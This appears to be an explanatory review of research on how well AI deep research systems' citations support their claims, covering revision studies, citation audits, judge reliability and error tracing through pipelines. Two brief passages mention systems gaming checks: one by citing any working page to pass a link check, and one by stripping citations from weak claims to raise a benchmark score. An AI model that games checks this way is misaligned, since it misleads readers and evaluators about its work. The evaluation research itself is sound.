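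The order of these steps can hide earlier mistakes. After the bad merge, no sentence cites the newspaper article, so the cleanup removes it from the reference list as unused. Every source listed in the finished report has a marker in the text, and nothing shows that there was ever a source for the flood.

### What happens when systems revise a report

More evidence is available on revision in general. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced MR DRE, a test of whether deep research systems can revise their own reports. They used questions from three existing sets, each with a list of points that a good report should cover. After a system had written its first report, it received one of three kinds of feedback:

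- *Content feedback* asked for a missing point or a correction.
- *Format feedback* asked for a change of presentation, such as a summary at the top, that should leave the content intact.
- *Self-reflection* simply asked the system to reflect on its report and revise it.

The five systems were OpenAI's o4-mini version of Deep Research, Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research, LangChain's Open Deep Research, Tongyi Deep Research and DR Tulu. They made over 90% of the requested edits in nearly every test. But they also damaged other parts of the report. Chen and colleagues define the *break rate* as

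points covered less well after revision / points at least partly covered before

The loss rate, averaged over the three kinds of feedback, ranged from 16% for DR Tulu to 28% for Sonar. It averaged 31% after content feedback, the highest of the three, and 21% after format feedback. In one case, the feedback on an article about the software company Palantir asked only for more varied sentence lengths, and the revision dropped a whole paragraph. Two of the researchers checked 60 of the judge model's decisions about such losses and agreed with about 96% of them.

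Citations also became less reliable. The next table shows the share of cited claims that their sources supported in the first report, and how that share changed after each kind of feedback. The figures are simple averages over the three sets of questions. Tongyi is missing because its developers didn't train it to cite sources.

| System | First report (%) | After content feedback (points) | After format feedback (points) | After self-reflection (points) |
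|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 69.1 | −14.5 | −14.4 | −6.6 |
| Sonar | 74.5 | −19.5 | −33.8 | −61.3 |
| LangChain | 76.4 | −6.9 | −3.6 | −5.5 |
| DR Tulu | 69.0 | −4.8 | −2.3 | −4.1 |

Sonar's collapse after self-reflection occurred because 68% of the revised reports had no citations. An average first report contained 153 claims, 126 of them with citations. After self-reflection, it still contained about 123 claims, but only about 25 had citations. Format feedback had a similar but smaller effect, leaving 21% of Sonar's revised reports without citations.

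OpenAI's reports lost about a third of their supported claims on average. One revised report, about the AI company DeepSeek, still ended with a list of 20 references, but one passage had lost all seven of its citation markers.

Even after further rounds of revision, the systems broke roughly 20% to 30% of the points they had covered before in the fourth version of a report. They also undid their own corrections. Sonar had made 90% of the requested changes after the first round of content feedback, but by the fourth version only 66% of all the changes requested so far were in place. Requesting several changes at once led to fewer breaks than requesting one, so it may be better to collect edits and make them together.

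Chen and colleagues then tried two fixes on the OpenAI system and DR Tulu. The first turned the feedback into a detailed edit plan, with instructions to change nothing else. The second gave the revision to a separate model, Qwen3-30B, which was good at following instructions and could search the web. Each cell in the table shows the break rate in percent, followed by the change in citation support in points.

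| System and feedback | No fix | Edit plan | Separate reviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, content | 29.6 / −22.2 | 16.1 / −26.3 | 10.7 / −30.4 |
| OpenAI, format | 19.1 / −19.9 | 14.5 / −31.7 | 16.8 / −16.3 |
| DR Tulu, content | 25.6 / −4.1 | 14.1 / +1.3 | 9.5 / −8.4 |
| DR Tulu, format | 13.1 / −1.8 | 12.1 / −0.6 | 12.6 / −1.4 |

Both fixes protected the content, especially after content feedback, but neither reliably protected the citations. The separate reviser was best at preserving the content of OpenAI's reports after content feedback and worst at preserving their citation support. The last cell understates the loss of support because it counts only claims that have a citation. Among all claims in those reports, cited or not, the share with support fell by 20.1 points. A system that cuts repetition therefore needs separate checks that the facts and their sources are still there.

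Most of these tests used small or older models. OpenAI's larger o3-deep-research also lost content and citation support, but Chen and colleagues could afford to test it on only ten questions.

Newer models make similar mistakes when editing other kinds of documents. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested 19 models on real documents from 52 fields, including accounts, recipes and computer code. Each model made a complex edit, such as splitting a ledger into separate files by category, and was then instructed in a new session to reverse it. A perfect model would restore the original, so any difference is an error. The table shows how much of the document was intact for the three best models after one round trip (two edits) and after ten round trips.

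| Model | After 2 edits (%) | After 20 edits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 |

These three models lost about 25% of the content on average after 20 edits, and the average loss across all 19 models was about 50%. A single pass to remove repetition is closer to the first column, where losses were between 3% and 6%. The errors were infrequent but serious, and the models gave no sign of them. Losses were larger in longer documents. Python code was the only field in which most models made almost no errors.

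Laban and colleagues gave four models basic tools for reading and writing files and running code, and the models' scores fell by an average of 6 points. The models still mostly rewrote whole files instead of changing individual lines, so this finding doesn't rule out better results from a program that deletes one marked sentence and leaves everything else alone.

Both studies test revision in general, and neither asks a system to remove repetition. Laban and colleagues' method couldn't easily test this, because a model can't restore a deleted sentence from a document that no longer contains it. No published experiment appears to compare the citation recall and precision of the same long report before and after repetition is removed. *TRACE* comes closest, but it merges claims about videos before they become a report.

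## How often do the cited sources support the text?

By 2026, nearly all the links in reports from leading models went to real pages on the right subject, but those pages often lacked the facts attributed to them. A May 2026 comparison of 14 models found that cited pages supported between 39% and 77% of the statements written by the commercial models. Other audits give quite different figures, partly because they count different things. The models and people who check the citations also make mistakes.

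### Working links, relevant pages and supported facts

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, gave 14 models a web search tool and asked them for cited reports on questions from two existing benchmarks. A program extracted each sentence with its citations and fetched the cited pages. Each citation then went through three tests:

- *Link works*: the page opens. Dead addresses, paywalls and sites that block automated visitors all fail.
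- *Relevant page*: a judge model reads up to 5,000 characters of the page and decides whether it covers the same topic as the sentence.
- *Facts supported*: a judge model looks on the page for the sentence's facts, figures and dates. The citation fails if the page contradicts them or lacks them, or if the judge is uncertain.

Only the third test measures support. The table shows the results for the commercial models.

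| Model | Link works (%) | Relevant page (%) | Facts supported (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9 | 91.1 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2 | 89.8 | 58.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 54.2 |
| OpenAI Codex | 96.9 | 91.9 | 54.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9 | 88.3 | 51.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
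| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7 | 82.9 | 45.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |

GPT-5.4 scored highest on links and second-highest on relevance, but the pages it cited supported fewer than half of its statements. Newer models were not consistently better, as Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Opus 4.5. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, came second. Three open-weight models produced a cited report in 17% to 40% of attempts, and between 24% and 51% of their citations passed the third test.

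When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program also applies it to the uncited sentences before it, which probably lowers the scores. If the citation was only for the last sentence, the earlier ones can fail because the program checks them against a source that wasn't cited for them.

The sample may also be smaller than the 130 queries in the question set. Success rates such as 83.3% and 16.7% can't come from 130 attempts, but they are consistent with 30 attempts per model, or a multiple of 30.

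### Does more searching help?

Onweller and colleagues also varied the number of tool calls, such as web searches, that two of the models could make. The table shows the share of citations that passed the third test.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 (%) | Claude Opus 4.6 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 45.9 | 74.4 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 69.2 |
| 50 | 38.0 | 61.2 |
| 70 | 35.5 | 61.7 |
| 100 | 37.2 | 58.7 |
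| 150 | 16.7 | 57.9 |

As the number of calls rose from 2 to 150, support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and by 22 for Claude. Relevance stayed above 92%, so the models were still finding suitable pages. Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, in which a model that combines many pages no longer matches each fact to the page it came from.

That is plausible, and it agrees with the experiments in which systems did worse when they received more passages per section. But a model that has made only two calls can report few facts, and it may stay close to the wording of the pages it has just read. After 150 calls, it may attempt more specific statements that draw on several pages. The experiment didn't hold the number or difficulty of the statements constant, so part of the decline may come from the model attempting more statements or harder ones.

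The samples at each depth also appear small. Claude's scores at 50 calls, for example, are consistent with 30 supported citations out of 49. Small differences between neighbouring rows therefore mean little, although the overall decline is clear for both models.

### Addresses that do not exist

A link can fail because the page has disappeared or because the model invented the address. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* separates the two by looking up each failed address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. The study classifies an address as *stale* if the archive has a copy and as *hallucinated* if it doesn't. Some real pages were never archived, so a few of the addresses classified as hallucinated may have existed.

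Across ten models and products from the 2025 generation or earlier, 5.4% to 18.5% of cited addresses failed to open, and 3.0% to 13.3% did not appear in the archive. Google's deep research product had the highest rate of both. About 10.1% of the addresses from OpenAI's product failed to open, but only 3.5% were missing from the archive, so most of its dead links had once been real pages. For four OpenAI models with ordinary search, none of the failed addresses appeared in the archive.

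The failure rate also varied by subject. In a second test of 168,021 addresses from three models, it ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare.

Dead addresses in citations are easy to fix. The study introduced *urlhealth*, a small program that tests an address and checks the archive. Models could run it on their citations and replace the bad ones before finishing an answer. On 435 questions, the share of dead addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of addresses, often because the site blocked it. A check of 600 of these with a real browser found that 89% were live or merely blocked.

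However, the model has to act on the program's results. The much smaller GPT-5 nano ran the program but kept proposing addresses that the program had already flagged. Even a capable model can pass the check by citing any page that opens, so the program does nothing to ensure that the cited pages support the text.

### Errors per report

In *LiveResearchBench*, Wang, Ming and colleagues (2025) counted errors per report instead of calculating a percentage. Their benchmark has 100 expert-written tasks that require current information from the web. They ran 17 systems on it and checked the citations of three of the strongest on the two kinds of task that need the most searching, which ask for either a market analysis or a wide collection of information.

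A judge model with web access opened each cited URL. It used the title or opening lines to decide whether the page was relevant, and checked the claims only if it was. The table shows the average number of errors per report.

| Task and system | Invalid links | Irrelevant links | Unsupported claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide search: GPT-5 | 4.2 | 1.7 | 13.3 | 19.2 |
| Wide search: Grok-4 Deep Research | 6.8 | 6.8 | 33.4 | 47.0 |
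| Wide search: Open Deep Research | 5.0 | 5.2 | 19.7 | 29.9 |
| Market analysis: GPT-5 | 11.1 | 10.1 | 43.8 | 65.0 |
| Market analysis: Grok-4 Deep Research | 6.3 | 6.4 | 61.5 | 74.2 |
| Market analysis: Open Deep Research | 11.9 | 11.6 | 68.4 | 91.9 |

Unsupported claims made up between 66% and 83% of the errors. This is consistent with the 2026 comparison, where facts failed far more often than links. The error totals don't show which system is most reliable per claim, though, because longer reports have more opportunities for error.

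Wang and colleagues also count errors strictly. They expect every source attached to a claim to support it, so one claim with five bad citations adds five errors. In the lighthouse example, one source gave the tower's height and another gave its material. The sentence citing both gets full marks for citation recall and precision, but it could count as two errors under this rule.

Uncited claims, which a check of existing citations would miss, affect a separate score that starts at 100 and falls with each missing or misplaced citation. OpenAI's o3 Deep Research covered 85.0% of the checklist points, among the highest in the study, but scored only 30.9 for citing its claims.

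### The models of autumn 2026

The models in these audits are no longer the latest. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer deep research systems on 40 tasks in Chinese and English. Its grades included one for *evidence*, which covers both the quality of the sources and how well they support the claims.

| System | Evidence score (0–100) |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Deep Research (GPT-6) | 86.09 |
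| LongCat-DeepResearch | 83.60 |
| Kimi Researcher (Kimi K3) | 76.55 |
| Claude Research (Claude Opus 5) | 69.58 |
| MiniMax Agent (MiniMax M3) | 60.85 |
| GPT Researcher (GPT-5.5) | 59.11 |
| DuMate Deep Research | 50.24 |
| Gemini Deep Research (Gemini 3.7 Flash) | 46.11 |
| Qwen Deep Research (Qwen 3.8 Max) | 39.60 |

A judge model rated each report from 1 to 5 on some criteria and compared pairs of reports on others, and Wu and colleagues converted the results to a scale from 0 to 100. A score of 86 therefore does not mean that sources supported 86% of the claims, and a system's score depends partly on which reports it was compared with. The range of scores is still wide enough to suggest large differences between current products.

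The automatic evaluator and people also agreed least on the evidence grades. They gave the same verdict (first report better, second report better, or a tie) on 58.75% of 80 pairs, compared with 86.25% for overall quality. Letting the evaluator use the results of source checks did not change the overall agreement. People may give little weight to citation support when they choose between two long reports.

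*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) also tested several models of this generation, but it measured how much of a topic a report covers. Claude Opus 5 had the top score, 57.04%, which does not show how well its citations support the text.

### True claims without support

*AgenticFinBench* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) audits the newest models claim by claim in finance. It collected 4,140 answers to 230 real requests, such as questions about a company's prospects. The answers came from 18 combinations of a model and a *harness*, the program that gives a model its tools and instructions. The models included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon.

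The audit didn't test the citations printed in the answers. It compared each claim with the record of everything the system had retrieved or calculated, leaving out the model's own reasoning. A second stage tested the claim against that record and, where necessary, outside sources. There were four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Does the record support the claim? | What the second stage finds |
|---|---|---|
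| Grounded | Yes | Any result |
| True but ungrounded | No | Evidence confirms it |
| Unverified | No | Not enough evidence |
| Hallucinated | No | Evidence contradicts it |

The second stage confirmed as true between 42.72% and 91.45% of the claims that had no support in the record, depending on the model and harness. An audit that treated all such claims as false would therefore be wrong about many of them.

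A model that makes few true but unsupported claims can still hallucinate often. In GPT-6 Astra's answers, 14.78% of claims were true but not supported by the record, and only 0.9% of answers contained a hallucinated claim. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, run in a harness called Pi, only 1.48% of claims were true but unsupported, but 41.7% of answers contained a hallucination.

Across all 18 combinations, between 0.03% and 2.38% of claims were hallucinated, but between 0.9% and 47.0% of answers contained at least one hallucinated claim. The chance of at least one error grows with the number of claims. If each of 50 claims has an independent 1% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%.

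True but ungrounded claims probably come mostly from the model's memory, and the harness strongly affects how much a model relies on memory. Claude Opus 5.5 used no tools in 56.5% of its answers in one harness and in 9.6% in another. In a comparison of three models in three harnesses, the harness accounted for 28.6% of the variation in the rate of these claims, and the model accounted for 8.8%.

A claim that its source supports can still be false, because the source may be wrong. Models also contradict accurate data they have retrieved. For example, Kimi K3 wrote that shares in the toy company Pop Mart had risen 16.6% since the start of the year, when the prices it had retrieved implied a fall of about 17%.

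A true claim without a source is less harmful than a false one to readers who rely on the answer. But readers can't tell from the text which claims are true, so they have to research both kinds from scratch.

### Why the percentages differ

Two audits tested GPT-5.2. In *Cited but Not Verified*, the sources it cited supported 58.8% of its statements. In *HalluHard*, which used harder questions about research papers, the figure for the model's "thinking" mode was 48.4%. The harder questions explain part of the gap, but the audits also used different scoring rules, which alone can change a result by more than ten points.

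Suppose a report on the fictional Carrow Point lighthouse makes ten claims, six of them with citations. The cited sources support four of the six claims but not the fifth, and the page cited for the sixth no longer opens. Two of the four uncited claims continue an earlier sentence that has a citation, and its source supports one of them. The other two have no source.

| Scoring rule | Calculation | Support (%) |
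|---|---|---|
| Count only cited claims whose page opens | 4 / 5 | 80 |
| Count all cited claims, with half credit for the dead page | 4.5 / 6 | 75 |
| Count all cited claims, with none for the dead page | 4 / 6 | 67 |
| Let uncited claims take citations from earlier sentences | 5 / 8 | 63 |
| Count all ten claims | 4 / 10 | 40 |

The same report scores anywhere from 40% to 80% depending on which of these rules is used, and all of them are reasonable. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) states that most automatic checkers test only claims with a citation, and describes DeepResearch Bench's citation check as limited in this way. A system can raise its score on such a check by removing citations from weakly supported claims.

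*DEER* uses the fourth rule. A judge model identifies the earlier sentences that a sentence s depends on, and the checker uses the sources

V(s) = C(s) ∪ C(r₁) ∪ C(r₂) ∪ …

where C(s) is the set of citations attached to s itself and r₁, r₂ and so on are the earlier sentences. Onweller and colleagues do something similar in the opposite direction, by applying a citation to the sentences before it. Either rule brings more claims into the audit, but the program has to guess what the writer meant each citation to cover.

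Audits also differ in how they score inaccessible pages. *Cited but Not Verified* counts a site that blocks automated visitors as a failed link. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* does not count such pages as failures, because a browser check found 99.7% of them live. ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark for reports on computer science, can give half credit when only a source's title is available.

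### How reliable are human checkers?

Every automatic audit depends on human judgments, because researchers test judge models against people's verdicts. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) measured how good those verdicts are. They recruited PhD-level specialists, who proposed research questions in fields where they had published as first author. Deep research systems wrote reports on these questions, and each specialist checked claims from the three reports they felt most confident about.

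About a quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers. Most were real sentences in which the researchers had planted an error, such as a reversed cause, a missing qualification or a misattributed citation. The specialists knew that some claims were tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

The specialists judged 60.8% of the 143 test claims correctly. Planted errors appeared in 120 of the 143 claims, so rejecting every claim would have scored 84%. The specialists made 56 mistakes, and at least 33 of these must have been on claims with planted errors, because only 23 claims had none.

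This task was harder than checking citations, however, because the specialists had to judge each claim against the whole research literature, which can take hours per claim. Comparing a sentence with one cited page should be easier, so the 60.8% figure doesn't measure how well people judge whether a cited page supports a sentence.

Huang and colleagues then tried a procedure they call *Audit-then-Score*, which treats the labels as open to revision:

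1. A model checks each claim and compares its verdict with the current label.
2. Where the two differ, the model submits its reasoning and evidence.
3. A specialist decides which side has the stronger case and changes the label if necessary.
4. The researchers score the model against the updated labels.

After three rounds, each with a stronger checking system, the labels were right for 90.9% of the test claims. The specialists learned from the models without simply deferring to them. In 22.4% of the recorded decisions, they corrected their own mistake after seeing a correct verdict, in 13.3% they kept a correct answer when the model disagreed, and in 2.8% a wrong verdict misled them. The three rounds took about a third of the total expert time.

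The models also influence the labels, though, because two of the three rounds used versions of DeepFact-Eval, the researchers' own checking system. It later scored 83.4% on the finished benchmark, while four older fact-checking programs scored between 52.5% and 58.5%. This lead may partly be because the system helped settle the labels, although it also did well on other data sets.

Apart from the planted errors, 27.0% of the claims in the benchmark's test set were unsupported. The researchers picked important and risky claims, so the rate for whole reports is probably lower.

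### How reliable are judge models?

*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) compared the judge model in ScholarQA-CS2 with human experts. On the same claims, the judge and the experts agreed on citation recall 69% of the time and on citation precision 75% of the time. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was usually more lenient, so the benchmark's citation scores are probably somewhat too high. Reports from one system, Elicit, caused many of the disagreements, and excluding those reports raised agreement to 75% on recall and 81% on precision.

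Experts also disagree with each other. Two experts who compared the same pair of reports gave the same verdict on overall quality only 55.0% of the time. Hwang and colleagues found that some experts cared most about a report's relevance, while others gave more weight to citations. Agreement with experts' overall preferences is therefore a poor test of a citation judge, and Hwang and colleagues recommend asking experts about each measure separately.

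In a study of heart medicine, the model used as a judge often erred in the other direction. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) had GPT-5.4 answer 160 questions from memory. A smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini, then compared each claim with passages from the European Society of Cardiology's guidelines. They ran the test three times with four versions of the search, then checked by hand all 606 cases in which the judge had marked a claim as refuted by the guidelines.

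| Result of the manual audit | Cases | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The claim really contradicts the guidelines | 284 | 47 |
| The judge was wrong and the claim agrees with them | 235 | 39 |
| Another source supports the claim | 50 | 8 |
| The claim follows a different edition of the guidelines | 37 | 6 |

Fewer than half of the refuted claims were real errors. This doesn't require a very inaccurate judge. Let p be the share of claims that are wrong, s the share of wrong claims that the judge flags, and f the share of correct claims that it flags by mistake. The share of flags that are right is

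ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

If 5% of claims are wrong and the judge is right 95% of the time on both wrong and correct claims, the share of flagged claims that are wrong is 0.0475 / 0.095, or 50%. The other half are false alarms, because correct claims far outnumber wrong ones. In the cardiology study, the judge accepted 14,274 claims, so a false-alarm rate of about 2% was enough to produce this result. False alarms make up a larger share of flags as writing models improve, because real errors become rarer.

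A physician reviewed 100 accepted claims, without seeing the models' verdicts, to find out what the judge had missed. From this review, Masimov and colleagues estimate that about 452 of all accepted claims (3.2%) were wrong, with a 95% interval from 95 to 963. The judge may therefore have missed more errors than the 284 it caught. Its 606 flags are fairly close to the estimated total of 736 errors only because false alarms and missed errors partly cancel out, so a judge can give a reasonable overall rate while being unreliable about individual claims.

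GPT-5.4, a stronger judge, helped only partly. Given the same cases and passages, it confirmed 82.4% of the real errors but also repeated 113 of the 235 false refutations. The two judges agreed on 74.2% of 906 decisions, or 0.505 on the scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In the physician's review, 27.3% of the accepted claims that the second judge disputed were wrong, compared with 2.2% of the other accepted claims. People with limited time could therefore start with the claims on which two judges disagree.

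Running the same judge again also found more errors. With each version of the search, a single run found 36% to 41% of the distinct errors that the audit confirmed, and three runs together found 71% to 80%.

Judges did better in the finance audit, agreeing with the experts' final labels on 92.3% of decisions about the record and 91.6% of decisions about outside evidence. Two experts agreed with each other about as often. The finance judge was a newer model that could look for more evidence, whereas the cardiology judge had only five retrieved passages per claim. Accuracy on one task is a poor guide to accuracy on another, so each audit needs its own check against human verdicts.

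False alarms do more damage when a system acts on them. The cardiology system rewrote the claims its judge marked as refuted. The 235 false refutations concerned 75 different correct claims, and the system turned 15 of these claims into errors.

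## Where in the process do unsupported claims arise, and can they be repaired?

Hirsch and colleagues traced faulty sentences back through three deep research systems, because developers can't tell from a finished report's low score which part of the system to fix. In the best of the three, about 85% of the errors began at the last stage, when the orchestrator assembled the report. Two simple changes at that stage each raised citation recall by about five points. Other systems check each sentence against its source and revise the draft before finishing, which can correct some errors but not others.

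### Three systems and their components

The systems were Nvidia's AI-Q, ModelScope's MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, the top three open-source systems on DeepResearch Bench in May 2026. All three follow the common design. A *searcher* compresses the pages that a web search returns by copying excerpts or writing summaries. A *researcher* writes notes from the searcher's output, and the orchestrator turns the notes into a report.

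AI-Q also has a planner, which writes the outline. MS-Agent has a reporter, which drafts the report a chapter at a time before the orchestrator edits it. Different models may rewrite a fact three or four times before it reaches the reader.

### Testing each component against its own inputs

The usual citation check compares a finished sentence with the pages it cites. Hirsch and colleagues instead compare what each component writes with the text it received. If a searcher component fabricates a fact and the researcher component repeats it accurately with its citation, the researcher component passes the check. The judge model also has much less to read, because one component's inputs are far shorter than hundreds of full web pages.

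The judge, GPT-5 mini, tests one sentence at a time:

1. It copies out every passage in the inputs that supports the sentence, and a program confirms that the passages occur there word for word. If the passages together don't fully support the sentence, the error is a *hallucination*.
2. It sets aside the passages that have no citation. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the error is *uncited input reliance*.
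3. If the sentence itself has no citation, the error is *uncited output*.
4. It keeps only the passages whose citations all appear in the sentence. If these don't support the sentence, the error is *insufficient citations*.

Testing stops at the first failure, so each sentence gets at most one label. For the fictional lighthouse, suppose the orchestrator receives three notes: the generator was running by May 1928 (1), the light was visible at 18 miles in 1930 (2), and the keeper disliked the noise (no citation).

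| Sentence in the report | Error |
|---|---|
| A Dutch firm supplied the generator (1). | Hallucination: no note mentions a supplier |
| The keeper disliked the noise (1). | Uncited input reliance: the note has no citation |
| The generator was running by May 1928. | Uncited output: the note's citation is missing |
| The generator was running by May 1928, and in 1930 the light was visible at 18 miles (1). | Insufficient citations: (2) is missing |

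Only the hallucination adds something that isn't in the notes. The other sentences may well be true, but the reader can't check them from the citations. In a real example, AI-Q's researcher quoted Berkshire Hathaway on its plans to keep most of its major holdings and linked to the company's 1992 shareholder letter. The orchestrator paraphrased the quotation and dropped the link.

To test the judge, two graduate students labelled each of 50 sentences from AI-Q, and a third settled disagreements. The judge's labels matched the students' 76% of the time, a score of 0.62 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The first two students' agreement with each other was 0.71 on the same scale. The judge is good enough to show large differences between components, but small differences may not be real.

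### Few errors with one page, many with several

Hirsch and colleagues ran the systems on 20 questions and sampled up to ten sentences per component for each question. The table shows how often each component made a mistake. The last column shows each component's share of the errors in the finished reports, which the researchers measured separately.

| System and component | Model | Mistakes (%) | Share of final errors (%) |
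|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q: excerpts from single pages | Search service | 3.8 | 0 |
| AI-Q: summaries of several pages | Search service | 62.0 | 0.4 |
| AI-Q: planner | GPT-5.2 | 22.0 | 0 |
| AI-Q: researcher | Nemotron Nano 30B | 70.8 | 14.8 |
| AI-Q: orchestrator | GPT-5.2 | 30.9 | 84.7 |
| MS-Agent: excerpts from single pages | GPT-5 nano | 6.4 | 0 |
| MS-Agent: summaries of single pages | GPT-5 nano | 0.9 | 0 |
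| MS-Agent: researcher | GPT-5 mini | 46.6 | 0 |
| MS-Agent: reporter | GPT-5 mini | 61.6 | 47.4 |
| MS-Agent: orchestrator | GPT-5 | 16.8 | 52.6 |
| TrajectoryKit: summaries of single pages | gpt-oss-20b | 14.9 | 0 |
| TrajectoryKit: researcher | gpt-oss-20b | 50.0 | 0 |
| TrajectoryKit: orchestrator | gpt-oss-20b | 92.5 | 100 |

Components that handled one page at a time made few mistakes, while most that combined several pages made many. TrajectoryKit gives the clearest comparison because it uses the same small model for every job. That model made mistakes in 14.9% of sentences when it summarized one page, 50.0% when it wrote notes and 92.5% when it wrote the report. In MS-Agent, the weakest model wrote the most accurate text in the study, apparently because it had the easiest task.

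A summary of one page can hardly cite the wrong page, which rules out some kinds of error. But combining pages also led to more invented content. Hallucinations made up 79% of the mistakes in AI-Q's researcher notes and 92% in MS-Agent's.

The orchestrators of these two systems hallucinated less, with hallucinations accounting for 31% of the mistakes by AI-Q's orchestrator and none of those by MS-Agent's. Both systems use their strongest model last, and Hirsch and colleagues think the model's capability explains the result more plausibly than its position in the chain. TrajectoryKit fits this explanation, because it uses one small model throughout, and hallucinations dominate its mistakes at every stage. Hirsch and colleagues caution that this is an observation and not a controlled test, which would require running the same system with the same model in every role.

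### Why most final errors begin at the last stage

To find out which mistakes reach the reader, Hirsch and colleagues work backwards from the finished report. They first pick out the sentences that need a citation but are not fully supported by the pages they cite. Citation recall was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. For each faulty sentence, they apply the local test to the component that wrote it. If the component fails, they attribute the error to it and stop. If it passes, they trace the supporting passage to the component that wrote it and test that component, repeating this until they find an error or reach an original page.

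One AI-Q report stated that the US Space Force planned to put tracking data on objects near the Moon into shared databases. The orchestrator had taken this accurately from a researcher's note. The researcher had taken it from the search service's summary of several pages, but none of those pages mentioned such a plan. The sentence in the report cited real articles about the right Space Force office, so a quick look at the links would not have exposed the unsupported claim.

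A later rewrite can also hide an error. In another AI-Q report, the researcher invented a procedure, including commands, for scheduling capacity in Google's cloud software. The orchestrator reduced it to a vague statement, which is harder to recognize as false, and kept the link to Google's real documentation.

However, these chains are the exception. AI-Q's orchestrator made mistakes less than half as often as its researcher but caused almost six times as many of the final errors. The main reason is that everything the orchestrator writes in the report reaches the reader, while much of what the researchers write does not. Suppose the researchers write 1,000 sentences of notes and get 500 wrong, and the orchestrator writes a 100-sentence report and gets 30 wrong. If another 10 sentences in the report are wrong because they rely on faulty notes, the report has 40 errors, and the orchestrator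 caused 75% of them.

The method also assigns more errors to the end of the chain, because tracing starts there and stops at the first failure. An unsupported sentence is counted as the orchestrator's error even if the note behind it was also wrong. Using an uncited note is counted the same way, although the researcher left out the citation. A perfect orchestrator might therefore remove less than 84.7% of AI-Q's errors, since earlier components could still cause some of those sentences to fail.

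The kinds of error differed greatly between systems. Citation problems made up about 70% of the errors by AI-Q's orchestrator and 99% of those by MS-Agent's. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the internal code of a note, which means nothing to a reader. Each note lists the web addresses of its sources, so an ordinary program could correct many of these citations. TrajectoryKit has a more serious problem, because 95% of its final errors were hallucinations. Typically, its orchestrator invented a precise statistic and attached a real source that didn't contain it. Its reports still scored about as well as MS-Agent's on a general measure of quality.

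### Errors in planning and searching

Tracing back from a sentence can't reveal a question that the system never researched. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, follow the work in the other direction, as a system repeatedly plans, searches and summarizes. They reconstructed these steps from what six products displayed while working, and looked for four kinds of failure:

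- *Grounding*: a claim has no support in anything the system retrieved (fabrication), or the cited page doesn't support it (misattribution).
- *Noise*: the system retrieved relevant evidence but didn't use it.
- *Intent*: the plan ignores or misreads part of the request, for example by looking for any job when the user asked for a full-time one.
- *Propagation*: a planned step builds on an earlier false claim.

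The 100 test questions were deliberately difficult. Seventy-five came from existing benchmarks, chosen because two open-source systems hallucinated most on them, and another 25 were altered so that they had no answer. The rates below are therefore higher than ordinary users would see. The products tested date from around 2025, and newer versions have replaced most of them.

| System | Fabricated claims (%) | Misattributed claims (%) | Parts of the request ignored (%) | Steps built on a false claim (%) |
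|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0 | 11.0 | 18.8 | 1.1 |
| OpenAI | 14.6 | 7.5 | 4.2 | 0.6 |
| Perplexity | 9.8 | 12.2 | 18.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen | 11.5 | 11.4 | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| Grok | 15.1 | 12.6 | not visible | not visible |
| Salesforce | 10.6 | 21.4 | 28.5 | 0.9 |

Salesforce's system fabricated fairly little but often cited the wrong page. It also failed to address over a quarter of what users had asked for, which a citation check would not detect.

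Unsupported claims can also arise when a question has no answer. Gemini's system flagged none of the 25 unanswerable questions as such. Salesforce's flagged 80% of them, but it also failed to answer any of the 25 comparable questions that had an answer. OpenAI's system got 28% right in each group. Instructing a system to be cautious may therefore just replace invented answers with missing ones.

Zhan and colleagues emphasize errors that spread. In the Gemini and OpenAI systems, more than 57% of the false claims that led to later errors occurred in the first third of the work. Hirsch and colleagues found that most errors begin at the end, but they counted every faulty sentence in the report, including accurate ones with a missing citation, while the 57% covers only errors that led to others. Such chains of errors may be uncommon, since at most 1.8% of planned steps relied on a false claim.

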